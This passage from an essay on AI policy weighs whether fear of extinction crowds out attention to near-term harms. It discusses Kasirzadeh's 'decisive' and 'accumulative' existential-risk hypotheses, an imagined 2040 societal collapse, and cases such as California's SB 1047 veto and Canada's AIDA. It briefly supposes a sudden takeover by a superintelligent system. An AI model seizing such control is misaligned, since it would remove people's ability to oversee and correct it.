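Bareis and colleagues give a better example of influence on an institution. In October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on existential risk, became chair of one of the working groups drafting the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. His appointment suggests that people concerned about existential risk had gained influence, but it doesn't suggest that deepfakes or biased software got less attention as a result.

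Even if worrying about extinction were proven to distract people from AI's near-term harms, that would not affect whether AI could cause extinction. A hospital might spend so much on preparing for an epidemic that it neglected patients with broken legs. That neglect would be a reason to reconsider the hospital's budget, but it would not make the epidemic less likely.

### Kasirzadeh's case against separating the fears

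The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh objects to separating social harms from existential risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change is similar, because each emission is minor but the total can be disastrous.

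The argument has five steps:

1. AI causes many smaller harms to economies, politics and security.
2. These systems depend on one another, so harms can spread between them and reinforce each other.
3. Enough such harms could leave society so fragile that a further shock would cause an irreversible collapse.
4. An irreversible collapse is an existential catastrophe, even if some people survive it.
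5. Social harms and existential risks therefore cannot be assessed in complete isolation.

Kasirzadeh gives the example of an imaginary "perfect storm" in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments spy on their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals control vast networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts lead to financial crashes and riots. People no longer trust any source of information, so they can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

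*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* argued that today's AI could worsen other existential risks, while Kasirzadeh argues that AI's social harms could together become an existential risk. The early steps of this argument are plausible. Power failures spread from one station to others, and a single trading error can trigger a chain of automated responses in financial markets.

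The weakest step is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. Covid, for instance, quickly grew from a regional health crisis into a global one. But connections also help people recover. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence across borders within weeks of the first reported cases, and several vaccines were in use within about a year.

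Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage because it makes the account more realistic than a story about a single machine, and proposes simulations and monitoring for early signs of instability. But a more complex account can also be harder to test. Until such simulations exist and have predicted something correctly, the perfect storm is only an illustration of what might happen.

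It would help to know how much each harm adds to the chance of a collapse. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a collapse that killed everyone were 1% with deepfakes and 0.9% without them, deepfakes would account for eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. That would justify far more effort against deepfakes than their effect on elections does. But the true contribution might be a hundredth as large, or zero, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate it.

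Kasirzadeh's argument supports merging the two fears less than it may seem to. A footnote grants that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications, so anyone including cheating at school would still have to explain how it could contribute to a collapse. Kasirzadeh also recommends different responses to sudden and gradual catastrophes. International controls like those on nuclear weapons would address a sudden takeover, while a network of regulators would watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors and share what they found. The regulators would still have to judge each harm on its own evidence before combining them.

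### The practical cost of merging

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. Bareis and colleagues report that the proposal included an oversight board, mandatory safety tests and legal liability for large technology companies. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he worried about the burden on the state's AI companies, but also objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

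That last objection makes sense only if all the risks of AI are one problem that one law should solve. It is like rejecting a dam safety law because it doesn't cover swimming pools. Newsom didn't always treat the risks as one problem, since he signed separate bills on deepfakes, and he might have vetoed SB 1047 anyway because of its cost. Still, he vetoed a bill about catastrophes partly because of how it dealt with other harms, and California had no comparable law until he signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later.

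Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows the harm in the opposite mistake of treating AI as one general danger that needs one general law. The government introduced the bill in 2022 to regulate "high-impact systems". Luccioni and LaCroix report that it stalled after legal scholars pointed out that it left the definition of these systems to later regulations. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Fear of extinction was not the reason for the bill, and the session ended for other reasons. But because the bill was so broad, protection against familiar harms had to wait while people argued about which systems counted as high-impact.

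Britain took a narrower approach to one of those harms with its 2026 crime and policing legislation, which Luccioni and LaCroix cite and which targets AI models that generate child sexual abuse material. Legislators could support that measure without agreeing on what "AI" means or whether it might end the world. Families suing over chatbots haven't needed a general AI law either, because they can use ordinary negligence and wrongful death law.
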